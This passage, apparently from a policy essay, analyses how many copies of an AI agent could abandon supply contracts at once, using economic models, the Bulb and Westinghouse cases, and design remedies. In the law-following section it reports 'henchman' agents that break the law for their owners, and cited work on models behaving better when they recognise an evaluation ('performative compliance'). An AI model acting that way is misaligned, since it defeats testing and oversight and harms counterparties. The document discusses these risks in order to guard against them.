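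Bulb had about 1.6 million customers, and the government paid to keep it running under a special administrator. This procedure is partly meant to stop a failure from spreading to the company that would otherwise take over the customers. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* put the cost to taxpayers at £3.02 billion by January 2023. Energy prices then fell, and Octopus Energy, which had bought the business, repaid nearly £3 billion in 2024. The Independent's *Octopus Energy to repay £3bn of taxpayer money used for Bulb takeover* reports that this left about £6 million uncovered. Earlier estimates of the cost had reached £6.5 billion, according to Energy Live News' *Octopus Energy's £3 billion payment to the government concludes the Bulb bailout*.

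In Eisenberg and Noe's terms, these were mostly first-round defaults, because the rise in wholesale prices hit each supplier directly. The levy and the government's money prevented later rounds, so the episode cannot show how far defaults would have spread without them. Preventing those rounds also depended on ten solvent suppliers taking on the customers. Suppliers told the National Audit Office that companies might refuse to take on customers in a future crisis.

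### Westinghouse's uranium

Westinghouse took a similar risk with far more money behind it. To sell nuclear reactors, it promised electricity companies fuel for years ahead. Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 9* recounts that Westinghouse at first bought uranium in advance to match its promises, but stopped in 1972. The price had been between $6 and $8 a pound for more than a decade. By September 1975 it was $26, and Westinghouse told its customers it would not honour the contracts.

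*Commercial impossibility, the uranium market and the Westinghouse case* (Joskow, 1977) examined Westinghouse's claim that the rise in uranium prices excused it from delivering. While its customers' lawsuits were pending, Westinghouse agreed to share out 14.9 million pounds of uranium that it had in stock or on order, at the contract prices, but it was still about 60 million pounds short. *Uranium Industry 1976 and Its Problems* cites an estimate that honouring the contracts would cost Westinghouse $2 billion over two decades, more than eight times its 1978 profit of $243 million.

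At least one customer, Florida Power and Light, was affected almost immediately. It postponed a $75 million share sale, citing the uncertainty that Westinghouse had created. But no customer seems to have failed as a result. Much of the fuel was due in later years, so customers had time to look for other suppliers, and regulated electricity companies can usually pass higher fuel costs on to households.

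The customers also accepted less than full damages. When the judge rejected Westinghouse's excuse in 1978, he said the customers were not entitled to anything near the full amount they had claimed, and pressed both sides to settle. The settlements accounted for most of the company's net loss of $74 million in 1979. Westinghouse recovered some money by suing uranium producers for alleged price-fixing. By April 1981, settlements with 18 of them had brought in more than $100 million and favourable terms on 23 million pounds of uranium, according to the Multinational Monitor (1981).

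Westinghouse's case suggests that a large debtor with other profitable businesses can absorb a loss that would have destroyed a specialist trader. It is weaker evidence about simultaneous breach by many parties, because one company broke all the contracts, so a single judge could supervise the negotiations and every customer knew who owed it money. If 100 small suppliers had each owed a hundredth of the uranium, few would have had other profits to draw on.

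### What can stop a cascade

Companies that owe each other money can often cancel the debts against each other. Suppose the failed supplier pays its creditors 50 cents on the dollar, and the manufacturer owes it $4 from an earlier deal. If the two debts stay separate, the manufacturer pays $4 and receives $5 on its $10 claim, netting $1. If it can deduct the $4 first, it claims the remaining $6 and receives $3. Insolvency law usually allows this, but the extra $2 comes from the supplier's other creditors. Cancelling debts among a larger group requires an organiser, such as a clearing house.

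A cascade stops at the first company with enough capital. The manufacturer in the chain needed $3 instead of $2. But when it receives only half the damages it is owed, each further $1 rise in the spot price adds 50 cents to the capital it needs, so a reserve large enough for ordinary breaches may be too small for a mass breach. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets can also shut out some that have little money but would be worth having in the market.

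Insurance is another protection, but the sellers who most need it are the least likely to buy it. In Shavell's accident example, 70 percent of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the person with $30,000 would never bear. The law can require insurance, but insured sellers may take less care if the insurer cannot monitor them. Buyers can instead insure themselves against a supplier's failure. Either way, an insurer that expects a few claims a year may be unable to pay 100 in one week. The British levy avoided this problem by collecting the money after the failures, from households that could not opt out.

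A debtor short of cash may have something else that the creditor wants. Westinghouse's largest uranium settlement, in May 1979, was with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public electricity producer. The TVA valued what it received at $130 million, while Westinghouse put its own cost at $36 million. A former TVA lawyer quoted by Power Magazine thought both sides were exaggerating somewhat, but some of the difference was real. The package included mineral rights in Wyoming that were worth more to the TVA than to Westinghouse because the TVA already owned reserves nearby.

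The three companies in the chain could also do better by settling with delivery of the goods instead of damages. Suppose the supplier can still make the unit for $16. It has $5, so it can afford to make the unit if the manufacturer pays $11 instead of $10. The manufacturer then sells the unit to the customer for $12, earns $1 and keeps its capital, and the customer gets the unit instead of $7. This works only if the supplier's agent has not yet cancelled the materials and someone proposes the deal before the manufacturer fails.

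## When breaches that each look efficient add up to a loss

In the example of the 100 sellers, each has promised to sell a unit for $10. The unit is worth $20 to the buyer and now costs $16 to make. Outside suppliers have 20 spare units at $13 each. Some sellers should breach, because a spare unit costs $3 less than a new one, but further breaches cause harm once the spare units run out.

### How many breaches are worth having

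Total surplus is what the goods are worth to the buyers who get them, minus what it costs to supply them. Contract prices and damages drop out of the sum, because they only move money from one party to another. If every seller performs, each unit creates $4 of surplus and the total is $400. If 20 sellers breach and their buyers take the spare units, 80 units create $4 each and 20 create $7 each, for a total of $460. Every further breach leaves a buyer with nothing and destroys $4. For *k* breaches:

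*up to 20 breaches: surplus = 400 + 3k*

*more than 20 breaches: surplus = 460 − 4(k − 20)*

| Breaches | Units the sellers make | Spare units used | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $400 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | $460 |
| 35 | 65 | 20 | $400 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | $340 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | $140 |

In this market, breaches cause a net loss once there are more than 35 of them. If all 100 sellers breach, the market is $260 worse off than if none had, and $320 worse off than if 20 had, which is the best number. Yet however many others breach, a seller that looks only at its own contract and the quoted price sees that making the unit costs $16 and replacing it costs $13.

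The figures are based on a true cost of $13 per spare unit, including anything another customer would have paid for it. If a spare unit cost more than $16 to supply, even the first breach would be wasteful.

### What damages can prevent

While spare units remain, a seller gains $3 by breaching, because it pays $3 in damages instead of losing $6 by performing. Once the spare units are gone, full damages are $10, so breaching loses it $4. Each breach changes total surplus by the same amount as it changes the seller's profit. A seller that knows how many others will breach and expects to pay full damages therefore makes the right choice for the whole market by considering only its own profit. If sellers decided in turn and could see how many spare units were left, the first 20 would breach and the other 80 would perform.

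The theory of efficient breach therefore does not support mass breach, and market-price damages discourage it. All 100 sellers will breach only if something goes wrong.

A shared forecasting error is enough to cause a loss. If all the agents rely on the $13 quote and breach, each seller owes $10 in damages and ends up $4 worse off than if it had performed. Together the sellers are $400 worse off and the outside suppliers are $140 better off, for a net loss of $260. The sellers pay for their mistake, but only after they have stopped production. They would have good reason to forecast better next time, though the next such shock may be years away.

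Better forecasting does not help if damages are too low. An agent that expects to pay less than $6 will breach even if it correctly foresees that the other 99 will too. Damages can fall that low because of a $5 liability cap, a court's use of the early $13 quote, or a seller's inability to pay. A shortfall leads to more breaches only if it brings damages below $6. A cap of $8 would leave stranded buyers $2 short but would still deter the 21st breach.

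Some evidence on penalties comes from American makers of generic injectable drugs. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* (2026) reports economist Anaïs Galdin's estimate that a penalty equal to half of the average firm's expected market profit would make drug shortages 35 percent less likely. The estimate comes from a model, and those shortages arise from unreliable factories rather than decisions to breach.

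The loss from mass breach also depends on sellers being unable to reverse their decisions. If 80 of them could restart production in time, total surplus would still be $460, and an early mistake would cost almost nothing.

### Choosing which 20 breach

The best outcome needs 20 sellers to breach and 80 to perform, but the sellers are identical. An agent should breach if it expects all the others to perform, because there are spare units, and perform if it expects all the others to breach, because the price will be $20. If all the agents make the same forecast and act on it, the forecast is wrong either way. Better reasoning cannot solve this as long as every copy of the model has to give the same answer.

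The agents can do better if each breaches with a certain probability. Let *P* be the chance that at least 20 of the other 99 sellers breach. An agent is indifferent between breaching and performing when:

*3 + 7P = 6*

The left side is the damages it expects to pay, and the right side is its loss from performing. *P* must therefore be 3/7, or about 43 percent, which happens when each agent breaches with a probability of about 0.19. On average 19 sellers then breach, but more than 20 do about a third of the time. Average total surplus is about $449. No other shared probability would give a higher average, because a seller's own gain from breaching matches the effect on total surplus. The sellers gain nothing, since an indifferent agent expects to lose $6 whether it breaches or performs. The extra $49 goes to the outside suppliers, who sometimes sell at $20.

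Each agent has to make its own random draw. If all the copies used the same random number, they would all breach together 19 percent of the time, and average surplus would be about $351, less than if none breached. The ordinary randomness in a language model's answers is unlikely to produce the right probability. If each agent had an even chance of breaching, about 50 would do so, and total surplus would be around $340. To calculate the right probability, 0.19, an agent must know that there are 100 sellers and 20 spare units, and few sellers in a real market would know either number.

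The choice is easier when sellers' costs differ. Suppose costs are spread evenly from $12 to $20, still averaging $16. The 20 sellers with costs above $18.40 should breach, and identical agents could each apply that cut-off to their own costs without any randomness. But they would have to know the cut-off. If they compared their costs with the $13 quote instead, nearly 90 of the 100 would breach.

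A better contract could in principle determine which sellers are excused. Klass describes an imaginary contract that lists in advance every circumstance in which performance is not worthwhile and excuses the seller in each, so that nobody needs to breach efficiently. For the 100 sellers, such a contract could excuse a seller only if fewer than 20 others had already been excused. One buyer and one seller can hardly write that term on their own, because neither can see the other 99 contracts. A queue for the spare units, open to all the sellers, could enforce that limit and would reach the full $460.

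### When a higher price is more than a transfer

When a 21st seller breaches, the price of a spare unit rises from $13 to $20. The 20 sellers already in breach now owe $7 more each, and their buyers pass that $140 on to the outside suppliers. The market as a whole loses only $4, from the unit that the 21st seller did not make. Economists call the effect on the other sellers a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect on third parties that works only through prices.

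*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) explains why economists usually ignore such price effects. Buyers lose what sellers gain from a higher price, so the two cancel out. People also change what they make and buy when a price changes, but if they were already doing the best they could, a small adjustment hardly affects their welfare. Both arguments assume that prices reflect true costs, that people know what they are buying, and that they can insure against risks.

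Those assumptions rarely hold. Greenwald and Stiglitz test a market by asking whether a small tax or subsidy could leave everybody as well off as before with money to spare. With no taxes to begin with, the spare money is:

*change in profits (Π) − extra money households need (B)*

Both terms count only effects that work through things other than prices, such as the average quality of the goods on sale. If a policy changes only prices, both terms are zero and the market needs no correction. With imperfect information or missing insurance, they are almost never both zero, so some tax or subsidy could make everyone better off.

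Dávila and Korinek (2016), in *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, separate two ways in which a price change can do real damage. One depends on who needs the money most. Suppose the sellers in breach are close to failing, so an extra dollar is worth $1.50 to them, while to the outside suppliers it is worth $1. The loss is then roughly:

*difference in the value of a dollar × units traded × price change = 0.5 × 20 × $7 = $70*

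Insurance would remove this loss. The outside suppliers profit from the price jump that ruins the sellers, so both could gain if the sellers paid the suppliers a regular fee and the suppliers paid the sellers after a jump. With complete insurance, a dollar would be worth the same to everyone and the $140 would be a pure transfer. If the outside suppliers were instead the ones short of money, the higher price would do some good.

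Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, had already shown with a numerical example that sensible individual choices can leave everyone worse off when nobody can insure. Two groups of people each produce a different good and decide how to divide their effort between two equally likely futures. Everybody would gain if both groups took slightly more risk in one version of the example, and less in another. The example proves that the problem exists but doesn't suggest that it is large, since the improvement in the first version is only about 0.1 percent.

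Lee and Zeckhauser note an exception for people who are "all in the same boat", with the same opportunities and the same luck. The 100 sellers are identical agents, so they are in the same boat as each other, but not as their buyers or the outside suppliers, who gain and lose in different circumstances.

The second kind of damage comes from borrowing limits. In Dávila and Korinek's model, a borrower may have to back its loan with assets:

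*loan ≤ φ × q × k*

Here *k* is the quantity of assets, *q* their market price and *φ* the share of their value that a lender will advance. Suppose a seller that wants to perform must borrow $4 a unit to finish production. Its machines would sell for $6 a unit, and its bank will lend 70 percent of that, or $4.20. Now suppose dozens of other sellers stop production and put the same kind of machine up for sale. If the price falls to $5, the bank will lend only $3.50. The first seller then has to breach too, although its contract was worth performing, and the others did not take this into account when they sold their machines.

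Borrowing limits can also send spare units to buyers that value them less. A buyer that values a unit at $30 but can raise only $15 will be outbid by one that values it at $20, which wastes $10 of value. The first buyer may eventually collect damages, but too late to use them in its bid.

A large price jump does not prove waste. Dávila and Korinek show that forced sales at very low prices can happen in a market that no regulator could improve, and that a market can be inefficient without them. To judge whether a mass breach was wasteful, one would have to know who could not insure, who could not borrow and which goods were never made.

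The plainest loss is goods that are never made, and its effects can spread beyond the buyers. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, American affiliates of Japanese firms found almost no substitutes for missing parts in the short run. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* cites research finding that they cut production nearly one for one with the fall in imports, and that American manufacturing output fell by about 1 percent. But replacement can sometimes be fast. When a fire destroyed Toyota's only source of a brake valve in 1997, the company recruited 36 new manufacturers, including a maker of sewing machines, and resumed full production after five days.

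Suppose each missing unit in the example costs the buyers' customers and workers a further $5 that no contract covers. If all 100 sellers breach, 80 units are missing, and total surplus falls from $140 to −$260. Full damages do not solve this problem, because they lead a seller to perform only if its cost is below $20, while the unit is worth $25 once the harm to customers and workers is included. If costs rose to $22, sellers would breach and pay full damages, and each breach that left a buyer without goods would still reduce total surplus by $3.

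The $5 has to be a net figure. After Southwest Airlines' mass flight cancellations in 2022, businesses at the destinations lost customers, but some of those customers probably spent the money at home instead. Similarly, a stranded buyer's competitors may pick up the sales it loses. Such offsetting gains are one reason courts rarely let outsiders sue for lost income.

Judges sometimes consider the effect on outsiders when deciding whether to order delivery. In *Sogefi v. Interplex*, a federal court temporarily ordered a supplier of car parts to perform, partly because a stoppage could close factories further along the supply chain. In *Almetals v. Wickeder*, another court gave a similar reason for protecting a distributor of a metal product that only one company could mass-produce. Both cases involved a single important supplier. None of the 100 small sellers could close an industry alone,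 so a judge looking at one contract at a time might see little public harm in any one breach.

### Contracts that fail when prices jump

A buyer that signs a fixed-price contract usually wants protection from price increases. Suppose next July's spot price has a 90 percent chance of being $9 and a 10 percent chance of being $19, for an average of $10. A buyer with a $10 contract pays $1 more than the spot price if it is $9 and $9 less if it is $19.

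If the seller's agent performs when the spot price is $9 but breaches without paying damages when it is $19, the buyer pays an average of $10.90. It would have done better without a contract, because it pays more than the spot price for protection that it doesn't get when the price rises. It would still do worse if it recovered half its loss, paying $10.45 on average.

A buyer cannot see this from the breach rate alone. A seller that breached in a random 10 percent of years would leave its buyer exposed to the $19 price only 1 percent of the time, at an average cost of $10. Both sellers keep nine contracts out of ten, but the first provides none of the protection the buyer paid for, while the one that breaches at random provides nearly all of it.

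Buyers who expected this would stop paying extra for a fixed price, or would agree to a price that follows the market. *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* describes a trade-off in which an indexed price removes the temptation to default when the market rises but also removes the buyer's insurance. A large trading firm may not mind losing that insurance, but a small manufacturer that has already published its prices for the year may have no other way to cover the risk.

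Breaches also hurt reliable sellers. If buyers cannot tell which agents will keep their contracts in a shortage, they will pay every seller a price based on average reliability. In Greenwald and Stiglitz's terms, average reliability is then a non-price variable that affects everyone's welfare, and each breach lowers it slightly for the rest. Klass makes a related point about opportunistic breach, in which one party takes the benefit of a contract without bearing its cost, as when a buyer keeps the goods and refuses to pay. Such a breach does not move resources to a better use, and if it goes unpunished, future sellers will give less credit and spend more on protecting themselves.

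Some buyers already pay for reliability. Clothing importers in long-term relationships with suppliers pay higher markups than those who buy on the spot market, and their imports fell less during the pandemic. Toyota built up stocks of parts after 2011, which kept its factories running for months during the chip shortage of 2021. If contracts became less dependable, more companies would have to bear these expenses, even in years without a shock.

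### The case for leaving room to breach

Banning every breach would also be costly. In the example, a ban gives up the $60 that the first 20 breaches create. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often agents would otherwise all breach together, which nobody knows. Suppose agents that are free to breach usually reach the best outcome of $460 but all breach together in a fraction *x* of price shocks. Their average is 460 − 320*x*, which beats the $400 from a ban as long as *x* is below about 19 percent. If each missing unit also costs outsiders $5, the limit drops to about 8 percent.

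Scarce goods may also have better uses than the ones named in the contracts, and someone has to find them. *Contract Remedies and Search Efforts* criticises the usual assumption that opportunities for efficient breach arise without effort. In its model, they depend on how hard each party searches. Expectation damages give the whole gain from a breach to the party that breaches, so the other party has little reason to search. The article proposes giving the gain to whoever found the better deal, or dividing it in fixed shares. A complete ban on breach would also give the seller less reason to search, unless the seller could negotiate a release.

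Breach can be too rare even when victims are fully compensated. *An equilibrium analysis of search and breach of contract, I* (Diamond and Maskin, 1979) models people who search at random for a partner in a single project. Someone in a poor match can keep looking, and can leave for a better partner if they compensate the old one. When two people in poor matches leave their partners for each other, damages make them consider all four people involved, but not the others who are still searching. Those others may benefit because they can now meet the two former partners, who are free to make a contract without paying damages. Diamond and Maskin mention a tendency towards too little breach for this reason.

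The abandoned partners in that model are useful to strangers. In the 100-seller example, the abandoned buyers compete for the same 20 units, which harms strangers. The model fits better when a seller breaches to serve another customer and its old customer is willing to trade with someone new.

High prices in a shortage can also pay for the next reserve of spare goods. An outside supplier that expects to earn an extra $7 a unit in one year out of five would spend up to $1.40 a unit each year to keep capacity ready. Some economists argue that the hope of such profits can even lead firms to prepare too much, because each wants to win sales from its rivals. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* concludes that firms more often prepare too little, though it acknowledges that direct evidence is scarce.

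Renegotiation could correct many bad decisions if the sellers can still produce. Once the price has risen to $20, most sellers would rather perform than pay damages, and a buyer without goods would gladly let its seller withdraw the notice of breach.

Negotiating before a breach is less helpful if both sides make the same mistake. Suppose the law lets every buyer insist on delivery. A seller would pay up to $6 for a release, and a buyer who expects to find a substitute at $13 would accept anything above $3, so they might settle on $4.50. If all 100 buyers' agents rely on the same quote, all 100 sign releases, and 80 then find nothing to buy. Total surplus is again $140, even though no one has breached. Those 80 buyers are also worse off than if their sellers had breached, because they gave up a claim worth up to $10 for $4.50.

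Sometimes performing a contract, rather than breaching it, harms outsiders. *The Social Cost of Contract* (Hoffman and Hwang, 2021) describes a Connecticut fair that cancelled a baby show in September 1916, during a polio epidemic. Walter Hanford, who had agreed to supply the babies, sued for damages. The fair could have held the show, and its promise to pay him was unconditional. But the court held that the contract was unenforceable if the show would have endangered public health, though Hanford could recover by proving that it would have been safe.

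Similar harm could change the result for the 100 sellers. Suppose making each unit uses electricity that the government sells at a capped price during a shortage, so households lose $5 of value per unit. The true cost of a unit is then $21, more than it is worth. Total surplus is −$100 if all the sellers perform and $140 if they all breach. Damages based on the buyers' losses would push the sellers towards performing, which is the worse outcome.

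Hoffman and Hwang found few cases like Hanford's. Courts nearly always enforce contracts even when third parties suffer, and the exceptions mostly involve disease. When judges did give weight to the public interest, they often looked for a compromise, such as rewriting the obligation or reducing the damages. An owner whose agent cancels a contract for the public good should therefore not count on being excused.

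Bagchi (2015), in *Other People's Contracts*, proposes a narrower rule, that courts should read ambiguous terms in the way that avoids harm to third parties. This rule could matter for a clause that leaves unclear when a seller's duty to deliver begins, as in the disputes over Venture Global's gas. But it is meant for concentrated harms, such as the effect of a merger on a company's employees or creditors. The harm from a mass breach comes from many contracts at once, and a judge interpreting one of them would have to know what the other sellers were doing to tell which reading would cause less harm.

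## How agents and markets could be designed to prevent simultaneous breach

As the previous section showed, all 100 sellers may breach either because their agents trust the same $13 quote or because the sellers expect to owe less in damages than the $6 a unit they would lose by performing. These causes need separate remedies, a better forecast for the first and damages that are sure to be paid for the second. Total surplus is $400 if every seller performs, $460 if exactly 20 breach, and $140 if all 100 breach.

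### Agents that perform by default

The simplest safeguard is an agent that keeps its contracts even when breach would be profitable. The most developed proposal of this type covers law in general. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes roles should refuse to break the law even when their owners tell them to. Such an agent stays loyal to its owner within the law. The alternative is what they call an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its owner more harm than good.

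The henchman resembles Holmes's bad man, but O'Keefe and colleagues think the henchman is closer to what the philosopher David Luban calls a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and obstructs attempts to collect. The difference may matter because the theory of efficient breach works only if the party who breaks the contract pays damages.

It is unclear whether a law-following agent could commit an efficient breach. O'Keefe and colleagues list breach of contract among the legal violations that someone could commit through a computer. But they most want agents to follow the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and they are unsure which other laws to add. They think the case for law-following is strongest for agents that exercise government power and are undecided about agents in private business. They suggest in a footnote that law-following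 agents might make private contracts cheaper to enforce. They do not discuss efficient breach, and neither does Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 40 scholars.

If every breach counts as unlawful, the 100 sellers' agents all perform. If contract law is not on the list, nothing changes. If the law requires a party only to perform or pay, as the dual performance view holds, an agent may still breach as long as it pays what it owes under the contract. Such an agent would not count on its buyer being too poor to sue, but if it relies on the $13 quote, it expects to owe $3 and breaches along with the rest. The buyers then receive full compensation if the sellers have the money and no cap applies, but 80 units still go unmade.

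An agent also needs a way to work out what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider, as one option, having it predict how a court would rule if nobody could bribe the judge or hide evidence. They worry that one judge's ruling might then change the behaviour of every law-following agent, and suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country. Without such a safeguard, a ruling that a price jump excuses performance could lead thousands of sellers' agents to stop performing on the same afternoon.

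Agents that always perform give up the $60 gain from the first 20 breaches, and the loss can be larger. If the cost of a unit rose to $22, making all 100 would destroy $200 of value. O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. The Lawfare proceedings also suggest that for many laws the right standard is probably less than perfect obedience, and note that people object to automatic enforcement even of traffic rules they agree with.

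An agent that may not breach can still ask the buyer for a release. As the previous section showed, this goes wrong if all 100 buyers rely on the $13 quote and sign releases before looking for goods. Sellers can prevent that by making each release take effect only once the buyer has bought a substitute. Suppose each seller offers $4.50 for such a release. The first 20 buyers each pay $3 more than the contract price and receive $4.50, so they gain $1.50, and their sellers each lose $4.50 instead of $6. The other 80 buyers find nothing to buy, so their releases never take effect and their sellers make the goods. Total surplus reaches $460 without anyone having to forecast the shortage.

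The price of a substitute would also stay at or below $16, because above that the buyer and seller would do better together if the seller made the unit. The arrangement requires each seller to keep its materials and production slot while the buyer searches. Sellers of goods with long lead times may be able to wait a few days but not a month.

### Whether the default would hold

In the supply-contract experiment described earlier, one added instruction sharply cut breaches, so it is easy to make agents perform their contracts by default, but also easy to omit that instruction. O'Keefe and colleagues describe every legal constraint as making the owner's goals harder to achieve, and they expect demand for "henchmen", agents that will break the law for their owners. The lower profits of the agents that kept their contracts fit that expectation.

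They suggest several ways to enforce the constraint. A regulator could test agents before deployment, though they are unsure when this is justified for private firms. The law could let people cancel a disadvantageous contract that a henchman induced them to sign. The government's own agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks an identity certificate showing it passed a minimum test of law-following. A large manufacturer could set the same condition for its suppliers without a new law.

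A certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can build lasting legal compliance into advanced agents, citing experiments in which models recognised an evaluation and behaved better during it. The result could be "performative compliance", where an agent looks lawful until oversight weakens. Supply contracts are also harder to test for because mass breach follows a rare shock. An agent could pass honestly in ordinary conditions and still abandon its contracts when the price doubles, if the test didn't include a price shock.

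Hernandez Delgado also points out that an agent trained on the letter of the law may look for the nearest alternative that the wording permits, as Venture Global did with its contracts. Training on the law's purpose avoids this, but the agent must then judge what a rule is for, which brings back the disagreements about values that law-following was meant to avoid. Hernandez Delgado therefore recommends testing for agents that defect only in some contexts and monitoring agents after deployment.

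Another of Hernandez Delgado's suggestions could help when sellers have too little money to pay damages. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts are not legal persons, but they hold separate assets that claimants and regulators can pursue. An AI agent could have a similar fund, perhaps built from its revenue, and need a regulator's approval before it starts trading. If each of the 100 sellers' agents had to keep $10 a unit in such a fund, an owner could no longer avoid damages by emptying the company. However, the $1,000 could not be used for anything else, which would be hardest on small sellers.

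### Agents that choose for all their copies

An agent that knows 99 copies of itself face the same decision has a reason to distrust the $13 quote. If it breaches, the others very probably will too, so it should compare a market in which all 100 perform with one in which all 100 breach. Each seller loses $6 if all perform and $10 if all breach, so self-interest alone leads the agent to perform.

The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality" in the 1980s. Many decision theorists reject it because one agent's choice does not cause the others' choices. They argue that the agent should pick the better response to whatever the other 99 do. That objection does not apply to a developer, or to a software company that writes instructions for a whole industry. Its choice of rule causes all the copies to act as they do, so it should judge the rule by what happens when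 they all follow it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the model should behave. It says that copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. When Claude cannot verify who is asking for something, the constitution advises it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. Claude is then choosing a policy, but the advice concerns requests from users. The constitution gives no rule for contracts that many copies might abandon together.

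Policy reasoning corrects a shared forecasting error, but it does not prevent breach when damages are too low. With a $5 liability cap, each seller loses $5 if all of them breach and $6 if all of them perform, so agents that maximize only their owners' profits still breach. They would perform if they also counted the buyers' losses, but an owner may not want to pay for such an agent.

| How the 100 agents decide | Total surplus with full damages | Total surplus with a $5 cap |
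|---|---|---|
| Each trusts the $13 quote | $140 | $140 |
| Each compares all breaching with all performing, for its owner's profit | $400 | $140 |
| Each always performs | $400 | $400 |
| Each performs unless its buyer has found a substitute and released it | $460 | $460 |

The agent also has to know which other sellers use its model. If 15 of the 100 sellers use it and the rest perform, all 15 can breach without exhausting the spare units, but if 30 use it and all of them breach, ten buyers go without. An agent negotiating for one company usually cannot find out which model the company's competitors use, what instructions they have given it or how many contracts they hold. The developer may be able to see some of this, but sharing it would reveal one customer's business to another.

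### When restraint becomes coordination

Sharing such information could also raise antitrust questions. Suppose the sellers' agents expect to pay full damages and each independently decides at random whether to breach. If each agent maximizes its own seller's profit, it breaches with a probability of about 0.19, as calculated earlier. If the developer instead chooses the probability that is best for the sellers as a group, it falls to about 0.14, because the group's rule accounts for the way each breach beyond the twentieth raises the damages that every other breaching seller owes.

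At 0.14, the sellers save about $36 on average compared with when they all perform, whereas at 0.19 they save nothing. The outside suppliers' average gain from high prices drops from $49 to about $5. Total surplus falls slightly, from $449 to about $441. The sellers have in effect agreed to hold down the price of substitutes, at the outside suppliers' expense.

American antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so competitors do not violate it merely by behaving alike. Buying the same AI model is not obviously an agreement. The legal risk grows if a software company collects competitors' private data and gives them all coordinated advice. In 2024 the US Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, of this kind of conduct. A rule that each agent must honour the contracts it has signed is much less likely to be challenged, since the law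 already requires that. This is one advantage of performing by default over a more finely calculated policy.

### Varied and random rules

Random choice can also spread breaches over time. Computers that share a network cable have long used a similar method. When two computers' signals collide, each waits a random interval before trying again. Suppose each of the 100 agents picks a random day in the next 30 on which it may cancel, and checks the price again that morning. About three cancel each day, and their buyers take the spare units, which run out after six days. If the quoted price takes another day to reflect this, about 23 sellers breach in total, and surplus is $448.

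This works without any agent knowing how many copies it has. It does require sellers to be able to wait and buyers to cover immediately, since otherwise sellers get no warning from the price. Owners also have a reason to shorten their own agents' delay, because a seller that cancels while spare units remain saves $3. If they all do this, the breaches happen together again, so a contract or a trading platform would probably have to impose the waiting period.

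Random timing does not prevent mass breach if breach remains profitable after the shortage appears. With damages capped at $5, a seller saves $1 by breaching even when a substitute costs $20, so all 100 sellers eventually breach. Buyers get a month's warning, but the supply of goods does not increase.

Varying how readily agents breach has a similar limit. As in the earlier example of sellers with different cost forecasts, variety prevents some breaches in a moderate shock but none in a severe one. If each agent under that cap breached only when it saved more than a private margin, and those margins were spread evenly from zero to $4 a unit, 25 of the 100 sellers would breach when a unit cost $16 to make. All 100 would breach at $19, even though the units would still be worth making. Buying models from different developers would have the same weakness, even if the models differed more than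 the tests described earlier suggest.

### Contract terms

Linking the contract price to the market is the usual remedy when sellers leave for higher spot prices, and the trucking research found that it removes most of the temptation. It does not remove the temptation in the example, where the seller's own costs have risen. If the contract price follows the spot price to $13, a seller still loses $3 by making a unit for $16. An agent that trusts the quoted spot price still breaches, because the seller owes nothing when the buyer can get a substitute at the contract price.

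Once the shortage raises the spot price to $20, the index-linked price lets a seller earn $4 by performing, so an agent that foresees the shortage performs even if its damages are capped or it could never pay them. Indexing therefore solves the enforcement problem but not the forecasting problem, while policy reasoning does the reverse. A contract can preserve some of the buyer's fixed-price protection by letting the price follow the index only between a floor and a ceiling.

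The parties can also agree on damages in advance. American courts enforce such a sum if it is reasonable relative to the expected or actual harm, and English courts enforce it unless it is out of all proportion to the victim's legitimate interest in performance. No fixed sum suits all 100 sellers. They all breach if it is $4, and none do if it is $8, even the 20 who should. A better term would tie the payment to the published spot price on the delivery date, so the seller would owe $3 if substitutes still cost $13 and $10 if they cost $20. This term would also settle in advance which market price counts, a question that made a difference of $7 a unit in court.

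Such a term works only if the money to pay it is available. A seller could provide a standby letter of credit, under which a bank pays the buyer when the buyer presents the documents listed in the letter. If securing $10 per unit for three months costs 8 percent a year, that adds 20 cents to the price of each unit.

Contingency clauses excuse a seller when a named event happens, such as a port closure or a doubling of input costs. They can prevent wasteful production and expensive lawsuits. But if 100 contracts come from the same template, one event excuses all 100 sellers at once, and their buyers cannot claim damages. The clause could instead suspend delivery for a few weeks, or excuse only the part of the order the seller cannot produce. In the supply-contract experiment, clauses that forgave shortfalls did little to reduce breach, so agents may not use such flexibility well.

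Staged notice deals more directly with agents that all cancel in the same minute. A seller would first give ten days' warning and meanwhile keep its materials and production slot. The buyer would look for a substitute and report whether it found one. If all 100 sellers gave warning, 20 buyers would find substitutes, the price would rise, and the other 80 sellers would have time to withdraw their warnings and perform. Even if keeping production ready cost 30 cents a unit, or $30 in total, surplus would be $430, more than if everyone had performed.

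American sales law already allows something similar. A party that has announced it will not perform can usually withdraw the announcement before its next delivery is due, unless the other side has cancelled, changed its position or treated the breach as final. This right is of little use to a seller whose agent cancelled its orders for materials along with the contract. Staged notice would also let a seller threaten breach every time the price rose, just to reopen negotiations, unless the contract imposed a fee for each warning.

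### Clearing houses

In many financial and commodity markets, a clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so traders need not worry about whom they dealt with. To protect itself, the clearing house collects initial margin, a deposit against future losses, and variation margin, a daily cash payment from traders whose positions lost value, which it passes to those whose positions gained.

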